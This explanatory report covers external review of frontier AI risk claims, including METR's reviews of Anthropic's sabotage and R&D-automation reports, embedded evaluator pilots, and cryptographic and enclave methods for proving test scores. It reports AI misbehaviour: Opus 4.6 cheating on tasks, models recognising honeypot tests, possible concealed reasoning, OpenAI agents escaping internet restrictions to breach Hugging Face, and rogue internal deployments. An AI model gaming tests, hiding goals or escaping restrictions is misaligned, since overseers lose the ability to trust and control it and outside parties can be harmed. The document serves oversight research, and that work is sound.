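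An evaluator that writes its own risk assessment has to decide which dangers matter and gather its own evidence, as METR did for four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Reviewing a developer's report is less work, but the developer chooses the questions and the reviewer starts from a document written to persuade. Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published reviews of three Anthropic documents and described its process in enough detail to show what problems such reviews can catch.

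### The pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report describes the exercise as practice for duties that the company's safety policy might later impose. No decision depended on it, because Anthropic (2025) had already determined that Opus 4 was below the capability level at which those duties begin.

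According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted versions of the draft report on 20 August. It also received Anthropic's internal review, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind the decision about the capability level. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability. It then rated each major claim on whether the report gave enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed.

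The checklist led to the review's most useful discovery, that training may have put more than negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. This mattered because Anthropic's report used that reasoning as evidence, and a model penalised for what it writes may learn to leave out the worst parts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found the problem, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic apparently hadn't known this when it first answered, so no reader of the published report could have spotted it.

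METR had to rely on other answers it could not directly verify, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, to look for discrepancies. By publication, it had interviewed one and found no substantial inconsistencies.

METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and reasonable. But some redacted details about how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models mattered to its conclusions. It recommended that Anthropic summarise them, and Anthropic added some information to the public version.

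METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor, largely because Anthropic had revised its report. One remaining issue was that METR thought Opus 4 might learn to distinguish tests from real use without ever writing that down, so nobody would find evidence of it in the model's reasoning. METR was less worried about this because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

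Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with METR's review and the internal one, though they did not endorse every concern. They said the exercise had contributed to changes in training meant to keep models' written reasoning faithful and easy to monitor.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on a stronger model, Opus 4.6, on 11 February 2026. METR returned a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic revised the report by 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on the unredacted text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

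The report had five redactions, and METR thought publishing them would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. METR's complaints were minor. It thought Anthropic had labeled one passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive, and could have published part of another with little harm.

METR again agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about one of the four supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. That assessment relied heavily on artificial scenarios, including honeypots, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. METR expected models to be able to recognise such scenarios, so it thought good results would not be very informative unless Anthropic measured how often Opus 4.6 recognised them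 and how this changed its behaviour.

The same objection weakened other parts of the argument. Anthropic described eight ways a model might commit sabotage, and for three of them its case relied on the alignment assessment. METR only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic about those three.

METR had seen some misbehaviour from Opus 4.6, though it had not shown that the model was hiding anything. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure and detection methods for the two models. Cheating on a software task is much less serious than sabotage, but METR argued that Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor faults and so might have missed others.

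Anthropic's private answers to METR resolved some doubts and raised others. For example, Anthropic said that its published test of whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

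Anthropic's revisions removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions and recommends the first review because it covers the report as originally received (METR, 2026). Publishing both is good practice. If reviewers published only their reviews of corrected reports, readers would learn little about how far to trust a developer's first account, which is all they get when nobody reviews it.

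Anthropic could have vetoed both 2026 reviews, although METR says it wants to limit this power to redactions in future. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers would have noticed if none had appeared. METR reworded its description of one minor issue in the March review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and the May review needed no redactions.

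### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's third review was the most critical. It covered the section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) on the danger that AI could automate research and development. Very rapid progress might upset the balance of power between countries or leave people unable to control the systems doing the research. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe as very low because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in key fields.

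Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal test suite. On another, it scored 0.613, when a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, which asked whether the model, with better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

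For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up with participants, an internal review, and some results from its monitoring of the pace of AI progress. The reviewed section had no marked redactions for METR to assess. It relied on unpublished evidence, but METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published more of it.

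The survey's most basic fault was its scale. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 49 percent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1 percent. Replacing an entry-level researcher is not a catastrophe, so a 49 percent chance of it wouldn't imply a 49 percent risk of catastrophe. But Anthropic argued that the model lacked this ability, and the survey could not rule out that its staff thought this only slightly more likely than not.

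Five of the 16 had also changed their answers. Three had originally called such a replacement likely, and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been considering a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not similarly check whether any of the other 11 had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

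One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 participants put the chance below 50 percent, four of them after follow-up, and one gave no usable answer. METR's March review had repeated the claim that all five changed their answers to no. The mistake emerged only when METR examined the survey more closely for the later review.

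METR objected to the survey's wording too. The introduction described the survey to staff as a main input to "ruling out" a higher risk level, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". More broadly, METR's randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work.

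Better survey answers would still have left two gaps in the argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted evidence for it. Anthropic also considered only full automation, but progress could still accelerate enough to cause the harms Anthropic feared if AI ran every experiment and people only chose the direction of research.

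METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any risky field of science. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

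METR wrote two versions of this review as well, and sent both to Anthropic on 27 April. METR (2026) recommends the original version to readers, which treats the miscounted answer as a significant issue. The updated version assumes that Anthropic will correct the count and restore the word "modest" to its description of the survey, which had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools. In both versions, METR finds the evidence inadequate because the survey would be weak even if reported accurately.

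### Right conclusion, insufficient proof

In its May review, METR thought the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but did not think Anthropic had shown this. A rule that puts the burden of persuasion on developers therefore needs to specify what evidence counts. Anthropic would probably have lost if it had to rely on its own submission, but would have won on other people's evidence if the regulator could consider everything it knew.

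The earlier example, in which a regulator starts with a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous and accepts at most 1 percent, shows how this can happen. If the survey result is twice as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, it lowers the chance only to about 5 percent. If independent outside evidence is ten times as likely from a safe model, it lowers the chance further, to about 0.6 percent. The regulator can then reasonably accept the model while telling its developer that the survey was not good enough.

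Considering all the evidence seems fairer, since there is little point in restricting a model that everyone has good reason to think harmless. But some of METR's evidence existed only because Opus 4.6 had already been released. A regulator deciding beforehand whether to allow the release would have had the survey and perhaps some outside tests, but not months of uneventful use. The May verdict therefore doesn't show that the evidence available in February was good enough to justify release. Developers might also put less effort into their arguments if they expect evidence from use after release to fill the gaps.

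### How far a review reaches

A review is better at testing whether a reported result supports its conclusion than at testing the other four claims in the result. Once METR had the survey's answer options, it could see without access to the model that "below 50 percent" is a much weaker claim than "very low".

A review can also find errors in how a developer describes its tests, as METR did by comparing Anthropic's summary with the survey. But the developer chooses which records to share and may share only a summary of them. METR never received the conversations, so it could not have used them to count the answers again.

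Reviewers have less evidence for judging whether the developer tested the model now in use. Anthropic acknowledged that some of the survey participants' experience was with versions before the final one. METR could ask how the versions differed and judge whether the answers were plausible, but only a technical check can confirm that two sets of weights are identical.

A reviewer can tell when a developer's effort to elicit a capability looks weak, but not how much difference more effort would make. In March, METR objected that Anthropic had not used strong elicitation methods, such as extra training, when it measured how well Opus 4.6 could conceal its reasoning. Only a new experiment could show how the model would have performed with them. METR was better placed than most reviewers because it had its own measurements of Anthropic's models, collected for other purposes.

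A developer's claim that its report is complete remains the hardest to check. METR's checklist asked Anthropic to confirm that it had shared everything researchers would consider essential for estimating the model's dangerous autonomous abilities. METR also asked the company to let employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong or incomplete could object. These steps make a deliberate omission riskier, but they can't reveal something the developer has overlooked.

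Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, contained an example. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse did not cover the platforms where contractors rate its models. The February report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations its staff read, but it revised its February rating of the risk from very low to low. METR had not reviewed the sections on biological weapons, and nothing in them would have given a reviewer reason to ask about contractors.

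### After the May review

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can require an outside review of the company's risk reports. The Next Web reports that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report. In May, METR had found that Anthropic did not address the possibility that AI could accelerate research without fully automating it. Anthropic addressed this possibility in the August report and estimated that AI had made its own research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

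Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review a section of the draft. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and took 24 minutes. It described the section as candid and largely faithful, but wrote that part of the text was more reassuring than the full record supported. It also wrote that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, so that some evaluations had leaked into the training data, and that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not revise the report to address them fully.

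This was a useful check, and a model can search far more internal material in 24 minutes than a human reviewer could, but it wasn't an outside review. The reviewer was a Claude model assessing claims about Claude models, and its review includes this caveat. Anthropic chose the model, its instructions and what it could see, and readers can't independently confirm any of this.

People outside the company could respond only to the published text. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) examined the August argument claim by claim. He doubted that a model's ability to recognise tests only partly undermines alignment assessments, since a dangerously misaligned model would have the most reason to behave well when tested. He also rejected the claim that ruling out eight listed routes to disaster rules out the rest, because Anthropic had designed its defences with those eight in mind.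 Both are reasonable objections to the argument's logic, but as an outsider he found many of the supporting claims hard to evaluate. METR, by contrast, could ask Anthropic for more evidence on those claims.

METR has used part of this method with another developer. It had OpenAI complete a similar checklist of assumptions for GPT-5, but for METR's own evaluation of the model rather than to review OpenAI's argument.

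## How much more can evaluators verify from inside the company?

When METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, it depended on the documents and answers that Anthropic chose to send. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working on its premises. They could open the test logs themselves, or ask an engineer how many times the team had run the fifty tasks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that inspectors of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already work on site.

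On-site evaluators can also study dangers that arise before a model's release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on internet access during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

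### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Auditors rely heavily on what the company supplies at the low levels, then take less for granted and examine more of the company as the level rises. The table also applies the scale to the invented report of "7 of 50".

| Level | Basis of the audit | What an auditor might establish about "7 of 50" | Readiness in January 2026 |
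|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, about a particular system | Whether the score matches the records supplied | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider view of its risks | Whether reruns and internal records support the score | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
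| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a fuller range of systems and processes | Whether relevant results exist elsewhere in the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception | Whether the developer deliberately hid other runs | Not yet feasible |

Auditors might need access to the model's internals, its training, governance records, staff, and records of how the company allocates computing power, depending on the level. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. They would combine periodic deep assessments with extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and with automated monitoring in between.

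Auditors can realistically detect cherry-picked results only at AAL-2 or above. An auditor who receives accurate records of only the published run has little reason to doubt the score. With more access, the auditor can reproduce a sample of the developer's internal evaluations. A single rerun proves little, though, because the difference between a published score of 7 and a new score of 10 could easily be due to chance.

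A pattern across several tests is much better evidence. Suppose the auditor reruns ten different tests once each. If the developer ran each test once and published the result, each new score is as likely to be higher than the published one as lower, ignoring ties. Nine or more of the ten new scores will be higher only about 1 percent of the time. If the developer published the lowest of ten runs for every test, each new score has a 10 in 11 chance of being higher, and nine or more will be higher about 77 percent of the time.

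This method wouldn't catch a developer that cherry-picked only one result or left out a whole test. To catch either, the auditor would have to search the developer's records, which a dishonest developer could have altered. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule out deception large enough to matter, and nobody could yet carry one out when Brundage and colleagues published the AAL scale.

### Four companies open their doors

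METR's Frontier Risk Report tested how much companies would share with an evaluator that kept control of its own report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Each company also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress.

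METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. They saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response. This was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, which had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

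METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made one highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access for a conclusion that needed fewer caveats than METR's previous work. But METR still relied partly on the companies' assurances, such as that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

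The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. It also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

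### Leaving without a trace

A company could leave the project until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. A company could therefore read METR's private report before deciding whether to stay.

If developers can leave such a project silently after seeing their results, the public report can omit the worst-scoring developers, just as a developer can omit its worst test runs. Suppose the five developers with danger scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 all join, and those with 40 and 50 leave after reading their private results. The public report then covers three developers with an average score of 20, although the average for all five is 30. Even if every statement about the remaining developers were accurate, readers would get too favourable a picture of the industry.

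Readers can't correct for this by distrusting companies that publish nothing, because they don't know which companies joined. A company that left after a bad result looks the same to them as one that the evaluator never invited. In the disclosure game, readers at least knew which developers had published nothing.

A company that can leave silently also has more bargaining power if it stays. An evaluator that argues too hard about a redaction might lose the company's whole contribution, and the public wouldn't know why.

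On the other hand, some companies might have refused to join without this option. METR had no established process to copy, and it says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. A report on four companies with some unexplained gaps is probably more useful than no report. Publishing the list of participants at the start of later rounds would be a simple remedy. A company could still leave, but it would have to explain its absence.

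### The first evaluators on site

METR carried out the first embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR researcher spent three weeks there testing systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The researcher acted as a misbehaving agent and found several previously unknown weaknesses. A reviewer working only from documents might well have missed them. However, one person could examine only some of the monitoring systems.

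OpenAI hosted two exercises that summer. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how the agents had behaved. They initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

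The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More access would not have solved that problem without more people or more time.

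In the other exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the devices it lent them never left the premises. The researchers found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

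OpenAI received a 61-page report on this exercise. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. The evaluators had no right to disclose OpenAI's redactions independently.

All three visits concerned monitoring or a particular incident. They showed that outsiders can find faults from inside a developer's offices, but they didn't test how well an embedded evaluator can check a published score such as "7 of 50".

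### Terms of entry

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out seven choices that developers and evaluators have to make. These four matter most for checking reported results:

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Systems, staff and documents | The same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or senior alignment researchers |
| Timing | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced | Continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
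| Publication | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
| Escalation | No formal procedure, a senior employee, an oversight body, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government if they fail to act |

Timing affects what a developer can hide. A developer that chooses the date of a visit can finish its tests and tidy up the records before the evaluators arrive. An evaluator who is always on site could learn of a score of 30 before the developer has decided whether to publish it.

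The paper also proposes that the developer give evaluators any additional information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell them the reason. This resembles a burden of production. Suppose an evaluator asks for a list of every job that ran on the testing team's computers. If the developer objects that the list contains customers' names, it can remove them. If it objects that the list would help competitors, the evaluator can offer to read it on site. Knowing the reason helps the two sides negotiate, but the developer loses little by giving a reason that nobody else hears. The rule would be stronger if evaluators could publish every refusal that affected their conclusions, along with the reason.

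The recommended minimum scope covers the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them, and model alignment. It does not include checking scores for dangerous capabilities, such as those from a set of biology tasks. A developer could therefore host an assessment that met the minimum without anyone examining the omitted biology test.

Others doubt that outsiders can stay independent while working so closely with a developer's staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he warned that auditors who socialise with the staff will find it harder to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for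 cultural capture". The trade-off is difficult because evaluators and employees become friends through the same conversations that reveal undocumented tests.

Working inside the company doesn't stop models from recognising tests either, and it could add a small distortion. Krywko describes research by the nonprofit Transluce in which models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee, though the effects were small on average. An embedded evaluator with a company account might look like an employee to the model, and so see more cautious behaviour than the public would.

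### What became of the September pledges?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access too. By early December, Anthropic had given one evaluator roughly what Amodei promised, while OpenAI had signed narrower agreements with four evaluators. Neither programme appeared to have published an assessment yet.

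The companies and evaluators first had to agree on who would control publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express based on unnamed sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

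Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted content.

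Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. So the evaluator whose work is closest to a result like "7 of 50" has the weakest right to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

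A report that METR published on 5 November gives some idea of what deep access can reveal. METR spent from 12 August to 29 October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It had data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the work was separate from the September pledge and had begun well before it.

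METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included data from unreleased models, which readers of the card could not have used to check the card's figure.

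METR also saw a private version of the August risk report, whose public version had put the speed-up below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a true figure above two as plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on this and other private data and found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. The public wording may have been accurate, but it did not reveal how close the estimate was to two.

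Readers of the November report have a similar problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was at least free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The report was informative for people who trust METR's judgement but gave others little new evidence to examine.

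OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. In a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it promised evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which is the closest of the four tasks to verifying reported results.

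Critics argue that this falls short of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. He seems right, since few employees need approval for which colleagues they can talk to.

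Apollo's agreement is the best documented. It places six people inside OpenAI for four months, a period that should end around March 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and may ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can describe which questions it couldn't assess and how redactions affected its conclusions.

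The rules on conversations are more worrying for anyone trying to detect selective reporting. OpenAI approves a list of employees who may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo with something substantial, Apollo must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

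Suppose a developer with these rules has left a biology score of 30 out of its system card, and a scientist who isn't on the approved list knows about it. She may keep quiet if her employer will find out that she wants to talk. If she does talk, the evaluator will know which log to request. But if the developer withholds the log and refuses to confirm her account, the evaluator can publish only that the developer declined to confirm something and how this limits the evaluator's conclusions.

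## Can cryptography or secure hardware prove that a result is real?

Even an evaluator who works inside the company depends on records from the developer's own computers. Cryptography and secure hardware can reduce that dependence by letting outsiders run some checks themselves, and the highest assurance level, AAL-4, would rely on such tools. They can show that a particular model completed 7 of 50 particular tasks, but the developer claims more than that.

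### Fixing a model or a plan in advance

A commitment lets someone fix a piece of information now and reveal it later, or never, without being able to change it in between. Commitments usually use a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. If a developer publishes the fingerprint of its weights on Monday and shows the weights to an auditor on Friday, the auditor can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the weights haven't changed.

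A fingerprint alone does not hide a prediction that has few possible values. If a developer committed to a prediction that its model would complete 7 of 50 tasks, a reader could fingerprint all 51 possible scores and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by appending a long random number to the prediction before computing the fingerprint. It later reveals the number along with the prediction.

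An evaluator can commit to a set of dangerous biology tasks in the same way, without publishing them. The commitment shows only that the tasks have not changed since, so someone could still commit to fifty easy ones.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the model got the reported score, which a commitment to the weights doesn't show. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines such a proof as a method by which one party proves to another that a statement is true, without revealing anything beyond the proof itself.

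A model's answer comes from billions of additions and multiplications. The developer writes these steps as equations, commits to the numbers in them, and then has to pass checks at values it can't choose. Suppose it claims that two formulas always give the same result. If the formulas differ, and neither contains a power higher than 1,000, they can agree at no more than 1,000 values. A check at one value picked at random from two billion would miss the difference at most about once in two million tries. Proof systems reduce the whole computation to checks like this one and use a hash of the developer's commitments to pick the values. They also mask the numbers they reveal to keep the weights secret.

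*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zkSNARKs, which are compact zero-knowledge proofs, to test scores. The developer publishes the fingerprint of its weights, runs the model on every test question and makes a proof for each answer. Publishing all the proofs lets outsiders look for other faults in the answers, but it also reveals every answer. For a biology test, it would be safer to combine the proofs into one that reveals only the score. Later, a customer can challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from weights with the same fingerprint.

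Their system was far too slow for modern models. Each proof took 2,781 seconds, about 46 minutes, for a language model with 250,000 parameters. Each token the model writes needs its own proof, so a 100-token answer would take about 77 hours, though several computers could share the work. In tests for *NanoZK* (2026), the largest model the same toolkit could handle before running out of memory on a 64 GB machine was 512 numbers wide.

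Proofs have become much faster since. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens of output from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). Across the lengths tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. A sequence of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds, so fifty tasks of that length would take about five and a half hours to prove. But proving that sequence used 72 of the GPU's 96 GiB of memory, and the transcript of a long hacking task can be many times longer.

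Sable also isn't zero-knowledge. Someone who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could work out the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the weights. According to Solberg, it can prove answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters, in windows of 1,024 tokens. Its default proof covers only the single most likely token to follow the window. That might be enough for a multiple-choice question, but not for a long hacking attempt. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at about 71 to 93 times the time the model normally needs to process a prompt.

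The largest proof covers a large model but only short texts. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns audits of trained models, estimates the total time for models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding up the times for separate operations. In that design, the developer computes the commitment to its weights once and reuses it in later audits.

### A proof about a slightly different model

Companies usually run their models with floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of requests the machine is handling. A proof needs exact numbers, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers.

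The whole-number version of a model doesn't always behave like the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time, and scored 81.8 percent on a general-knowledge test where the original scored 83.2 percent. The conversion also changed how another model, Qwen3-32B, wrote. On 1,319 maths problems, the converted model opened 527 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. A similar shift could change a safety score by several tasks. To prove something about the model customers use, the developer would have to sell the whole-number version or show separately that the two versions behave alike.

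Song, an independent researcher, proposes proving the original model's answers instead. The developer would commit to a record of the computation, and the proof would check random parts of it, allowing for normal rounding. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also uses random samples in place of a full proof, and reports tests on a model with 7 billion parameters.

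Spot checks work well against a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, because nearly every step of the computation would then be wrong. They are much weaker evidence that a test score is real. At FlashProve-Next's default settings, a developer could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass, and changing a few tokens might be enough to turn a successful break-in into a refusal. The developer can lower the limit to a tenth by using 2,073 samples instead of 315, but a tenth of the tokens is still too many.

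### Running the test in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer with encrypted memory. Even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter what happens inside. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that a particular program ran on particular inputs.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run a safety test inside an enclave. The enclave starts from a public program and creates an encryption key, and the hardware signs both. The developer checks the signature, encrypts its model with the key and uploads it. The auditor does the same with its questions and scoring code, so neither side sees the other's secrets. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and produces a single score. The hardware then signs a statement linking that score to the fingerprints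 of the model, the code and the questions, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log. Customers can later use the model through another enclave, which won't start if the fingerprint doesn't match.

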